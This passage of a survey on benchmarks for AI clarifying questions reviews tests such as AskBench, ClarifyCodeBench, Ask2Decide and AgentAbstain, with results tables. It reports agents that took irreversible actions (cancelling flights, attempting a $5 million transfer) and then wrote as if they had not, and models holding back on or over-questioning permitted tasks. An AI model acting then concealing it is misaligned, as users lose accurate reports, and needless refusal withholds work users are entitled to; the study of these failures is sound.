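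4. A program or a language model compares the final answer with the correct one.

*CLAM* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2022) was an early test with a simulated user. It made one detail ambiguous in each of 200 trivia questions, so that "Where in England was Dame Judi Dench born?" became "Where in England was she born?" The tested model, a version of GPT-3, was given the ambiguous question, while the simulated user was given the original so it could say who "she" was.

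Kuhn and colleagues also read samples of the simulated user's replies in three datasets. The simulated user clarified correctly 98.8% of the time on the trivia questions, and 98.7% of the time when a question might refer to several earlier turns of a conversation. When two people or things shared a name, it did so only 67.7% of the time, because it sometimes mentioned a detail that fitted both. In those conversations, a model could ask the right question, still have no way to find the answer, and be marked wrong.

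### AskBench

Each of the trivia questions lacked one detail, but a real request can lack several. Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) introduced AskBench in *When and What to Ask*. They had a language model remove or blur details in 400 questions about mathematics, medicine, science and general reasoning, and list what it had removed as checkpoints for each question. One original question is about what an ECG suggests for a 65-year-old man with diabetes, high blood pressure and acute chest pain. The degraded version mentions only that a patient has chest pain. Its checkpoints are the man's age, his medical history, how suddenly the pain began and the details of the ECG.

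A mid-sized model, Qwen3-30B, plays the user, decides whether each message from the tested model is a question or an answer, and grades the result. The tested model has three turns and must answer on the last. The table shows how often it answered correctly, how often it resolved every checkpoint before answering, and how often it kept asking questions after resolving them all.

| Model | Correct answers | All checkpoints resolved | Asked again afterwards |
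|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.7% | 12.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.5% | 11.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.2% | 21.4% | 0.3% |

Gemini answered correctly more than four times as often as it resolved all the checkpoints. The missing details did matter, since Gemini averages about 93% on the complete versions of the four source datasets. But some questions are multiple choice, so a model can guess correctly. Zhao and colleagues also reviewed 50 of the degraded questions and found that the removed detail was not decisive in some of them. A model that doesn't ask about such a detail loses credit, even though it didn't need to ask.

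The last column is less reassuring than it looks because it counts only questions asked after every checkpoint is resolved. It misses pointless questions asked earlier, and a model that rarely resolves every checkpoint has little chance to fail. The checkpoint scores also depend on the judge. In a sample of 50 conversations, three judge models agreed with one another on 96% to 98% of final answers, but on only 60% to 80% of judgments about earlier turns.

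AskBench has a second set of 400 questions, which contain false claims. These test whether a model corrects the user, so they provide little evidence about whether it asks for missing information.

### ClarifyCodeBench

Programming tasks have the advantage that a computer can run the finished code. *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) removes one to three necessary details from each of 419 programming problems. "Output the square of A + B", for example, could mean (A + B)² or A² + B. At each turn, the model must either output code or ask exactly one question, with a limit of six rounds. GPT-4o compares the question with a list of key questions that two doctoral students wrote. If the question matches one of these, the tested model receives the removed detail. Otherwise, it receives a standard reply that nothing is ambiguous on that point, even if the question was sensible but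 not on the list.

The benchmark has two measures of questioning. The first, TKQR, gives more credit to key questions that come early. A key question is worth 1 on the first turn, 0.63 on the second and 0.5 on the third, and the total is divided by the highest possible total for that number of turns. The second, ORA, compares the number of question rounds, n, with a target, K, which is the number of key questions plus one for the round in which the model writes the code. Its formula simplifies to

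$$\mathrm{ORA} = 2^{-4(n-K)^2/K^2}$$

which is 1 when n equals K and falls as they move apart. The problems need 1.65 questions on average. GPT-5 ran with step-by-step reasoning and the other models without it.

| Model | Questions per problem | TKQR | ORA | Correct code, incomplete problem | Correct code, complete problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.26 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 27.2% | 35.0% |
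| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 38.2% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.22 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 29.8% | 43.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.54 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 39.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 27.7% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 41.1% | 52.5% |

Five of the six models asked fewer questions than the problems required. Gemini asked more, but many of its questions were irrelevant. When two details were missing, even the best model asked about both in only 8% of cases. Claude asked less than a quarter as many questions as GPT-4o but wrote correct code more often, because it is better at programming. It may also have memorized some of the missing details, since the original problems are public.

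### ClarifyMT-Bench

The simulated users in AskBench and ClarifyCodeBench answer politely and to the point. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) pairs each of 1,020 ambiguous requests with six kinds of user reply, making 6,120 short conversations. The user may give a precise, vague, off-topic, contradictory or factually wrong reply, or may refuse to clarify and tell the model to answer anyway. The tested model reads the conversation so far and either asks or answers. It should answer after a precise reply or a refusal, and ask again after the other four.

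| Model | Correct after a precise reply | Correct after a refusal | Correct after the other four, average | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 69.2% | 40.7% | 80.7% | 72.1% |
| o3 | 55.9% | 56.5% | 68.2% | 64.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.7% | 14.5% | 92.8% | 72.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36.8% | 35.6% | 94.1% | 74.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96.6% | 72.9% | 44.5% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 93.8% | 59.8% | 73.6% | 74.7% |
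| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3% | 44.4% | 83.6% | 71.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70.4% | 39.0% | 88.4% | 77.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70.0% | 31.5% | 82.8% | 72.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68.0% | 49.1% | 73.6% | 68.6% |

Luo and colleagues conclude that models ask too little, especially as a conversation goes on. Qwen2.5-7B fits this conclusion best, choosing correctly on 87.4% of first turns but 20.9% of third turns, by which point only the four unhelpful kinds of user remain. But the table also shows a good deal of over-asking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked again in 63% of cases where the user had already given a precise answer, and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept asking 85% of the users who had refused.

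These figures probably overstate how often models ask in ordinary use, because ClarifyMT-Bench presents asking as one of two options. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on real requests to a commercial assistant and found that the models asked a question in response to fewer than 11% of the underspecified ones. ClarifyMT-Bench also fixes the user's replies in advance, so it can't show whether a model's own question would have worked.

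### Ask2Decide

*Ask Before You Optimize*, a planning test from September 2026, scores an assistant by the hidden requirements it recovers before it sets up the problem. But a model can recover many hidden facts without learning anything that affects its answer. Ask2Decide, from *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), accounts for this by using a solver, a program that finds the best plan mathematically, to calculate how much each hidden fact matters.

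The benchmark has 43 planning tasks, such as routing deliveries, rostering nurses and scheduling runways. The agent receives a short request and the organisation's records, including distances and vehicle capacities. An operator, played by a person or a program, knows several facts that are missing from the records, such as "vehicle 1 must be back at the depot by 10:00". The agent can ask about them, use a solver and submit a plan. If the operator rejects the plan, the agent can revise it twice. A separate program scores every plan under the true conditions. The loss is 0 for the best plan and 1 for an impossible one. For any other plan, it is the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best, capped at 1.

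#### The regret of a hidden fact

The regret of a hidden fact h is the loss that the safest plan could still incur if the agent doesn't know whether h holds. If ℓ(x) is the loss of plan x, it is

$$\Delta_h = \min_x \max\{\ell(x \text{ if } h \text{ does not hold}),\ \ell(x \text{ if } h \text{ holds})\}$$

Suppose the shortest delivery plan covers 100 kilometres and brings vehicle 1 back at 11:00. If the vehicle has to be back by 10:00, this plan is impossible and its loss is 1. The shortest plan that meets the deadline covers 120 kilometres. Its loss is 0 if the deadline applies and 0.2 if it doesn't, since it is then 20% longer than necessary. The 120-kilometre plan is the safest choice, so the regret is 0.2.

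Now suppose that vehicle 2 may have to be back by 10:40, but the shortest plan already brings it back at 10:00. The same plan is best either way, so the regret is 0. Most tasks include control facts like this, which resemble a relevant fact but leave the best plan unchanged. Of the 235 hidden facts, 131 are relevant and 95 are controls.

How much a fact matters can depend on what else the agent knows. In one shared-ride task, vehicle 1's early return has a regret of 0.353 for an agent that knows only the records, but 0.007 for one that knows all the other hidden facts. A 25-minute limit on each ride has a regret of 0 for the first agent and 0.141 for the second. A fact can also change the result without being worth asking about. In a candy-blending task, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the highest possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best recipe stays the same, so the regret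 is 0.

Unlike the value of information, regret measures the worst case instead of an average, so it needs no probabilities. It understates the possible loss for an agent that never thinks of the fact. In the delivery example, such an agent would choose the 100-kilometre plan and lose 1 if the deadline applied, although the regret is only 0.2.

#### Results

Four models from 2026 attempted all the tasks with a simulated operator. For comparison, each also attempted them with every hidden fact provided at the start. The last two columns show which facts the operator had disclosed before the first plan.

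| Model | Questions per task | First plan impossible | First plan's loss | Loss with all facts given | Final plan's loss | Relevant facts learned | Control facts learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.42 | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.45 | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 | 0.45 | 43% | 38% |
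| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.62 | 3% | 0% |

When given all the facts, the models produced impossible plans in only 5% to 28% of tasks, so most of the failures came from missing information. The models learned relevant facts only slightly more often than control facts. Each model attempted each task once, and the difference for any one model could be due to the selection of tasks.

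Asking more questions didn't solve the problem. On 17 of the larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task, and its questions uncovered 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the controls. It could have done better by using the solver to check which possible restrictions would change its plan and asking only about those. Tang, Fan and colleagues suggest building an agent that ranks its questions this way.

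The test makes asking harder than it would be in practice because the operator answers only questions about a specific object. "Any other constraints?" gets no useful reply, whereas a real dispatcher would probably mention the vehicle that has to be back early. The rule prevents an agent from collecting every fact with one general question, but such a question is often the most sensible one to ask first. Without the rule, the rate of impossible plans would probably be lower.

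The final plans are much less informative about asking than the first plans. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions, yet its loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62 after the operator rejected its plans, because the model learns from a rejection that something is wrong. The other three models' losses started far apart and ended within 0.03 of one another. The benchmark's main score therefore uses the first plan.

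### What the measures reward

The simplest measure is whether the model asked when something was missing. A model that always asks gets a perfect score, even if its questions are useless. In *PersonaCUABench*, a 2026 test of agents that operate a computer, only 24% of 609 questions concerned a requirement the user had left out. Another 53% concerned something the user had already stated, and 23% had nothing to do with any requirement. One estimate in *AM-Bench* (2026) gives any run containing a question the average result of runs that had complete information, so a model that asked "Can you tell me more?" every time would be treated as if it had learned everything it needed.

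The table compares two extreme strategies on several measures. The CLAM figures come from its experiment, where ordinary prompting almost never led the model to ask a question. The rest follow from how each measure works.

| Measure | Always asks | Never asks |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete requests on which the model asked | 100% | 0% |
| Correct choices in ClarifyMT-Bench | 67% | 33% |
| ORA in ClarifyCodeBench, if "always" means two questions | 0.83 | 0.06 |
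| Final accuracy in CLAM | 53.5% | 34.3% |
| Complete requests answered at once | 0% | 100% |

In ClarifyMT-Bench, asking is the right action for four of the six kinds of user, so a program that always asked would beat o3 and Qwen2.5-7B. On ORA, a model that asked two irrelevant questions per problem would score 0.83, well above DeepSeek's leading 0.50, while one that asked exactly the key questions and then wrote its code would average only 0.64, because K includes the coding round and n does not.

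It is better to measure whether a question drew out the missing fact, but this measure also has loopholes. TKQR divides the model's total by the best total possible in the number of turns it used, so a model that asks about one of three missing details and then stops gets full marks. Checkpoint scores can favour long lists of questions. A model that asks for ten details in one message may resolve every checkpoint in a single turn, though the user has to write ten answers. ClarifyCodeBench avoids this by allowing only one question at a time.

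Final success is closest to what the user cares about, but it mixes the ability to ask with the ability to do the task. Toles, Huang and Yu (2025), in *Learning and Evaluating Factual Clarification Question Generation Without Examples*, separate the two by measuring how much of the lost performance a question recovers:

$$\text{recovery} = 100 \times \frac{R_{\text{with reply}} - R_{\text{incomplete}}}{R_{\text{complete}} - R_{\text{incomplete}}}$$

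where R is the score on the final task. If a model scores 40 without a fact, 60 with it and 50 after the user's reply, recovery is 50%. GPT-4o's questions recovered 41.7% and Llama 3 8B's recovered 26.9%. But a dummy program that merely repeated the original task as its "question" recovered 22.5%. The program that answered the questions apparently preferred facts that shared words with them, so the dummy often received something useful by accident.

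All of these measures need to be read alongside the number of needless questions a model asks about complete requests. In CLAM, Kuhn and colleagues compared always asking with a method that first judged whether the question was ambiguous. Final accuracy was almost the same, at 53.5% for always asking and 54.8% for the selective method. When correct answers that followed a needless question earned only half a point, the scores were 40.4% and 53.9%.

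Neither AskMind, the part of AskBench with missing details, nor ClarifyCodeBench's interactive test contains any complete requests. Zhao and colleagues used another dataset, IN3, to check for over-asking. One of their models, trained to correct false claims, asked about every vague task but answered only half of the clear ones directly. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all the clear tasks directly and asked about 11.8% of the vague ones. All the published rates are multiples of one-seventeenth or one-eighth, so the comparison probably covers only 17 vague tasks and eight clear ones.

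### How simulated users differ from people

A simulated user normally has a complete description of what it wants, never loses patience and replies to every message. A real person shopping for a laptop may not have settled on a budget, and one asking for tax advice may not remember last year's income. Toles and colleagues note that "Did you earn more than $X?" is easier to answer than "Exactly how much did you earn?", but most simulated users can answer either question equally well, so the tests don't reward asking the easier one.

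*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun et al., 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users in the role of customer on 165 customer-service tasks, with the same agent serving both. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulated users, up to 77.8%.

The simulated customers were more polite than people and often supplied their details without being asked, which left the agent with less to ask about. A person might say that they need help with a return under the name Sarah, while a simulated customer gives a full name, email address, order number and date. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages as a customer were short, compared with 29.0% of people's. The people were following written instructions, so real customers, who have to work out what they want, may differ even more from simulated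 ones.

Simulated users can also make a test harder. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared them with human participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulations overestimated agents' success on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. They were least accurate as substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. Using a different model to simulate the users changed an agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points.

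Ask2Decide has similarly mixed results. Nineteen people played the operator in 79 sessions covering 22 tasks. With people, 32.9% of the agent's first plans were impossible, compared with 48.5% with an ordinary simulated operator. After revisions, the order reversed, with 7.6% impossible with people and 6.1% with the simulated operator. This was mainly because people responding to a wrong plan left out the fact that would have corrected it in 43% of their replies, compared with 7% for the simulated operator. People often said only that the plan was wrong.

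Tang, Fan and colleagues used these sessions to build a more realistic operator, called CalOp. At each turn, CalOp chooses a behaviour based on how often people behaved that way, selects the facts to reveal, and writes the reply. It withheld the correcting fact 48% of the time, and its replies were about twice as close to people's as the ordinary operator's were across 11 measures. The comparison somewhat favours CalOp because the researchers developed several versions and measured them all against the same conversations. The participants were also not professional dispatchers, and the software could point them to the relevant note.

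The choice of operator changed the scores but not the main conclusion. Across 24 tasks, DeepSeek's first plan was impossible in 14 with the ordinary operator and in 16 with CalOp. When either operator disclosed everything at the start, the first plan was impossible in only one or two tasks.

Telling a simulated user to behave more like a person does not reliably make it more humanlike. When Zhou and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks, some of its behaviors became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point scale.

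### Elements of a sound test

These problems suggest several requirements for a test of clarification:

- The missing facts should change the right answer, and the test should include similar facts that don't. A run with complete information shows how much of a model's failure is due to the gap.
- Some requests should be complete, and some should have no answer that the user could help the model reach. AskBench, ClarifyCodeBench, ClarifyMT-Bench and Ask2Decide give no credit for abstaining, so they test only part of a three-action policy.
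- Some missing facts should be available without asking. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a phone, distinguishes details that the agent can find in the user's history from those that only the user knows. Forcing the agent to spend time on clarification raised its success rate, but a larger share of its questions were unnecessary.
- Researchers should check the simulated user's replies. In *SWE-Clar*, a test based on 100 paid software jobs, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) have a second program review each reply for accuracy and for details the agent didn't ask about. *MIRA-Math* (2026) restricts the program that holds the facts to a structured offer or refusal, so that researchers can trace which question obtained which fact.
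- The scores should separate learning a requirement from meeting it. After the conversation in SWE-Clar, one copy of the agent answers questions about what the client wants while another builds the software. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5% on the questions, but only 67% of its programs passed every test.
- The score for asking should come from the first answer, before any correction, with the number of questions and the length of the replies reported beside it.
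- Researchers should run programs that always ask, never ask or repeat the request. If one of these does well, the measure needs changing.
- People should complete a smaller set of the same tasks, including easy and hard ones. Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting whether the ranking of the agents stays the same, since a simulated user could shift every score by ten points and still identify the best agent.

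## Tests of agents that can act before asking

An agent is a language model that can operate software, for example to send an email, delete a file or buy a ticket. Suppose a traveller tells an agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. If the agent cancels first and then finds that the next flight has no window seats, the traveller has no flight and it is too late to correct the agent.

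The agent can also check for window seats before it cancels anything. It can fill many other gaps in a request the same way, by reading a calendar, an order history or a mailbox. In the value-of-information calculation, a question is worth more when a wrong guess could cause irreversible harm, and less when the agent can look up the answer.

### AgentAbstain

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether agents stop before a harmful step. Its benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software such as file systems and travel booking sites. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and hold back on the other, which differs in a single respect.

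There are eight reasons for holding back, such as a broken tool or a record marked confidential. Two of them concern clarification:

- Missing parameter (39 pairs): The complete task is to find the boarding pass email for booking STN-48291 and save the attached ticket. The other version omits the booking code, and the inbox contains several emails that could fit.
- Ambiguous action (30 pairs): The complete task is to revise an email and save it as a draft without sending it. The other version tells the agent to "finalize" the draft, which could mean saving it or sending it.

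In about half the pairs, the user wants the agent to do something, such as save, send or delete a file. For these, a program checks the log of the agent's actions, and GPT-5.4 judges whether the agent's final message raised the problem. The agent passes the second task only if it left the critical step undone and told the user about the problem. It fails if it sends the email and then asks whether it should have. In the other pairs, the user wants only information, so the result depends only on the final message.

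The main score, paired accuracy, is the share of pairs in which the agent handles both tasks correctly. An agent that always acts or always asks scores 0%. As in AbstentionBench, a clarifying question gets the same credit as declining, and nobody replies to it.

### Missing parameters and ambiguous instructions

The 17 models that Liu and colleagues tested averaged 51% paired accuracy for missing parameters and 39% for ambiguous actions. In some pairs, the model failed the complete task, so the table also shows how often a model held back correctly when it had succeeded on the complete version. The eight models listed include the highest and lowest paired accuracy in each category.

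| Model | Missing parameter: both tasks correct | Missing parameter: held back if complete task correct | Ambiguous action: both tasks correct | Ambiguous action: held back if complete task correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 76.1% | 33.3% | 34.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 71.2% | 33.3% | 37.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.3% | 73.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.6% | 56.3% | 43.3% | 50.0% |
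| GPT-5.4 | 51.4% | 67.0% | 50.0% | 66.9% |
| GLM-5 | 49.1% | 60.3% | 53.3% | 64.4% |
| GPT-4o | 43.8% | 51.5% | 19.2% | 22.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.2% | 36.9% | 28.1% | 32.1% |
| Average of all 17 models | 51.0% | 63.2% | 38.9% | 47.6% |

A typical model that could carry out the clear version of an instruction failed to hold back properly about half the time when the instruction was ambiguous. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on missing parameters but was below average on ambiguous actions.

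One likely reason for the difference is that a missing parameter often makes the request visibly incomplete. Without its code, the boarding pass request reads "for booking in my Gmail", whereas "finalize the existing draft" looks complete. In single-question tests, models also ask more often when the wording is obviously incomplete. But they do not always ask. When Gemini 3 Flash was told to find "the email from about Noah Patel's birth details", it forwarded an email and saved a record without asking which email the user meant.

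Small differences between models' scores mean little here. A single pair changes a score in the ambiguous category by more than three points, and when Liu and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 on the whole benchmark three times, its result changed on about a fifth of the pairs.

### Acting first and objecting afterwards

Across all eight categories, the agents held back correctly in 59.9% of the tasks where they should have. In 17.8%, they left the critical step undone but didn't tell the user that anything was wrong. In 19.7%, they neither held back nor objected.

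In the remaining 2.6% (115 cases), the agents acted and then wrote as if they had not. These cases are the most dangerous because the user may believe that nothing has happened. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In another, three models tried to transfer $5 million from an account containing less than $5,000, and only the lack of funds stopped them.

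These agents were no more careful when a task involved changing something, although agents should be. Their final messages mentioned a problem in 63% of these tasks and in 62% of tasks that only required information.

Liu and colleagues also added a sentence telling agents that they could ask or decline if an important detail was unclear. This raised Gemini 3 Flash's paired accuracy over all categories from 40.1% to 55.6%, and a stricter instruction never to guess raised it to 62.9%. Claude Opus 4.7 already held back often, and its score fell from 59.1% to 55.5% with the first instruction and 51.2% with the second. Under the stricter instruction, it held back on 41% of the tasks it should have carried out, up from 19%.

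### The Yes-Man Syndrome

*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) tested models that plan a robot's movements from a photograph and a written instruction. The benchmark has 1,250 photographs and 6,069 instructions, none of which the robot should carry out as given. Examples include instructions to move "the wooden block" when there are several and to hand over a rubber duck when there is none.

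The benchmark counts a clarifying question as abstaining. Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained most often, on 39.0% of the instructions. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a model made for robots, abstained on 16.5%, and Qwen 3.5 27B on 9.2%. Together, the six models abstained on 41.3% of instructions that mentioned an absent object, but on only 2.6% of those that could refer to several objects. The largest group of GPT-5.4's failures, which Yeke and colleagues sorted by cause, was 964 cases in which the model simply picked one plausible target.

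The rule also gives credit for pointless questions. For example, no reply from the user would let a robot with only a camera and a gripper tell whether an orange smells bad. The user could most easily supply the missing information in three of the eight categories: ambiguous objects, vague instructions such as "Move that over there", and personal preferences. These make up 1,908 of the instructions, or 31%.

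Some of the failures also seem reasonable. In 287 cases, GPT-5.4 planned to search for the object before acting, which a real robot could do but a model with one photograph cannot. Moving the wrong block is easy to undo, so a guess may be less trouble for the user than a question. The benchmark does not account for how serious a mistake would be.

Telling the models to abstain when appropriate raised Gemini Robotics's score from 18.2% to 90.8% and GPT-5.4 Mini's from 15.4% to 88.3% on a sample of 1,000 instructions. But every instruction calls for abstention, so the test doesn't measure whether the models would also start questioning clear instructions, as Claude Opus 4.7 did in AgentAbstain.

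### Several agents sharing one person

A person who supervises several agents can't answer all their questions at once. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, October 2026) models this problem mathematically. In its running example, each of a manager's agents handles a purchase but lacks one requirement, such as the longest acceptable delivery time. The records of earlier orders may contain that requirement.

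In each period, an agent can search the records, do work that doesn't depend on the missing fact, or wait. It can also send the manager a question and carry on working or searching. If it finds the answer first, it withdraws the question. The manager is available in some periods and answers at most one question in each. The aim is to minimise the combined burden of delays, searches, interruptions and the manager's time.

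Each failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the answer. Let p be the probability that they do, and α the chance that one search finds the answer if it is there. After k failures, the chance that the next search succeeds is

$$q(k) = \frac{p\,\alpha\,(1-\alpha)^k}{1-p+p\,(1-\alpha)^k}$$

If p is 0.6 and α is 0.5, this chance is 30% for the first search, 21% for the second and 14% for the third. An agent with no other work should therefore ask after a certain number of failed searches, which depends on the costs. In one example, the agent should ask at once if an interruption costs 1.5 or less, after one failed search if it costs 3, and after three if it costs 8.

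It can be better for an agent to ask sooner when it has other work to do, such as comparing prices, while it waits for the manager's answer. An agent with no other work would waste that time, so it may as well search first. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, asking immediately is the best policy overall even though it raises the probability that the manager has to answer from 50% to 75%, so asking fewer questions doesn't necessarily make better use of the manager's time.

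### The Pairwise Coordination Policy

The order in which the manager should answer questions depends on all the agents. Suppose purchase A is urgent and its missing fact is probably in the records, while purchase B is less urgent and its missing fact is probably not there. In one such case, the manager should answer A first. But if a still less urgent purchase C joins the queue and only the manager knows its missing fact, the manager should answer B first. The agent handling A will probably find its fact in the records while the manager answers B, which leaves the manager free to answer C. No fixed priority score for each purchase can produce both orders.

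Calculating the best plan exactly becomes impractical as the number of tasks grows. Wang and colleagues' Pairwise Coordination Policy (PCP) approximates it from smaller problems:

1. For each task i, it calculates the lowest expected cost if the task had the manager to itself, V<sub>i</sub>.
2. For each pair of tasks, it calculates the lowest expected cost if the two shared the manager, V<sub>ij</sub>.
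3. It subtracts the separate costs from the shared cost to find how much the two tasks get in each other's way:

$$\Delta_{ij} = V_{ij} - V_i - V_j$$

4. In each period, it chooses the plan with the lowest immediate cost plus estimated future cost. The estimate is the sum of all the separate costs and all the Δ terms.

Suppose the manager is available half the time and two agents can only wait for an answer. Each period of delay carries a penalty of 4 for the first agent and 1 for the second. The manager should answer the first agent, which makes the second wait two extra periods on average, so Δ is 2.

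In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, PCP's cost averaged 0.07% above the lowest possible. Always asking without searching cost 30.9% more than the lowest possible, and searching once before asking cost 43.1% more.

### The supplier-selection experiment

Wang and colleagues then had a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, carry out the work. Each agent had to choose the cheapest of four suppliers that could deliver in time, without knowing the deadline. It could extract the suppliers' quotes and calculate their full costs before it knew the deadline. A search returned six documents. If the search succeeded, one of them contained the true deadline. The rest were decoys, such as drafts and requirements for other purchases. A scripted manager answered the agent's questions.

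Four agents worked at a time. Each period of delay cost 1 per agent, and each question cost 0.1 to send and 0.5 to answer. The table shows the average total cost over ten groups of purchases in each setting.

| Manager available | Cost of a search | PCP | Always ask | Search once, then ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.1 | 12.6 | 13.4 | 20.1 |
| Always | 1.5 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 25.3 |
| A quarter of the time | 0.1 | 31.5 | 42.1 | 44.5 |
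| A quarter of the time | 1.5 | 40.3 | 46.6 | 45.4 |

When the manager was always available and searches had a high cost, PCP also asked every question without searching. Its total cost of 13.4 was 2.4 for the four questions plus 11 for the delays. PCP's advantage was largest when the manager was scarce. In the last setting, a first search had only a 24% chance of success, so it was not worthwhile for a single agent. PCP still made 3.6 searches per group, because each success freed the manager to help another agent. It asked 3.0 questions per group, compared with 4.0 for always asking.

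The comparison seems to understate how well searching once can work. The agent searches only after finishing its other work and asks only if the search fails, so the manager can never answer while the agent is working. An agent that searched at the start and asked as soon as the search failed would probably do better, but the comparison does not test this.

The experiment also doesn't test whether a model can decide when to ask, because the policies made that decision with the correct probabilities. GPT-6.1 Sol read the documents and did the calculations, and all 640 of its supplier choices were right. No agent could guess the deadline, although guessing is a common failure in AgentAbstain. With only ten groups per setting, the savings varied widely, especially when the manager was scarce.

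### When to ask during a long task

Suppose a manager tells an agent to prepare the quarterly sales report and email it to Sam. The agent doesn't know whether to use fiscal or calendar quarters, and the address book has two Sams.

The agent should settle the first point before it starts, because every table in the report depends on it. It can check last quarter's report, then ask if the answer isn't there. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of delay by giving agents missing information at fixed points in a task. The table shows results from MCP-Atlas, a set of short tasks that require software tools. A task counts as a success if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

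| When the agent received the information | Goal was missing | Data source was missing |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

Information about the goal lost most of its value within the first third of the task. But on Gulati and colleagues' programming tasks, agents that learned the goal 90% of the way through still succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 46% for agents that never learned it. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that information arriving after the halfway point is worse than none. A late answer can still help if the agent can redo its work.

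The question about Sam can wait longer, because the agent can write the whole report without the answer. But if the agent asks only when it is ready to send the email, the manager may be busy and the finished report will be delayed. Wang and colleagues' model suggests that it is better to send the question early, keep working, and withdraw the question if the answer turns up.

Sometimes an agent can find out that information is missing only after it starts work. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests this with programming and database tasks in which agents gradually discover that information is missing or contradictory. Questions asked at the start could not cover everything, so an agent also needs to be able to stop and ask later.

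If the agent also needs to know whether to attach the underlying spreadsheet, it can ask that together with the question about Sam and interrupt the manager only once. It should ask about quarters without waiting for that message, because it might otherwise build all the tables wrongly. Wang and colleagues' results don't show how much batching would save, since their manager answers one question at a time.

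When models from late 2025 could choose whether to ask, they often asked late or not at all. Gulati and colleagues ran three of them 100 times each on office tasks with missing information. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. For a question like the one about quarters, halfway through is too late. Asking sooner and more often was not enough to succeed at these difficult tasks, since GPT-5.2 completed only 3% of its sessions successfully, while Claude completed 11%.

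## Training experiments: why models answer too soon and what changes it

An assistant model first learns to predict text, then to imitate example replies, and then to produce the replies that people prefer. In the preference stage, a rater usually reads a conversation and ranks several possible next replies. If a user has asked who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*, the candidates might be "Scarlett Johansson" and "Which film do you mean?" The question looks like a delay next to a finished answer. The rater never sees the better answer that the question could have led to, so the ranking favours a guess.

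*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) presents this reward explanation for why models answer too soon as speculation. *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (Herlihy, Neville and colleagues) makes the same conjecture and adds a second reason. Raters did not send the requests themselves, so they may misjudge what users wanted, and they may prefer longer answers than users do.

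### Evidence for the reward explanation

The most direct evidence comes from *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023), which took conversations between people and had a model write the expert's next message at each point. Human emotional supporters asked for clarification in 3.05% of their messages, and GPT-3.5 never did.

To find out which stage of training causes the gap between models and people, researchers trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, first on example replies and then on preferences, and tested ten saved versions from each stage. Training on examples had no measurable effect on whether the model asked at the same points as people. Agreement with people then fell as preference training went on, with a correlation of −0.78 for clarifying questions. In the preference data, questions were less common in the preferred replies (13.77%)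 than in the rejected ones (18.35%).

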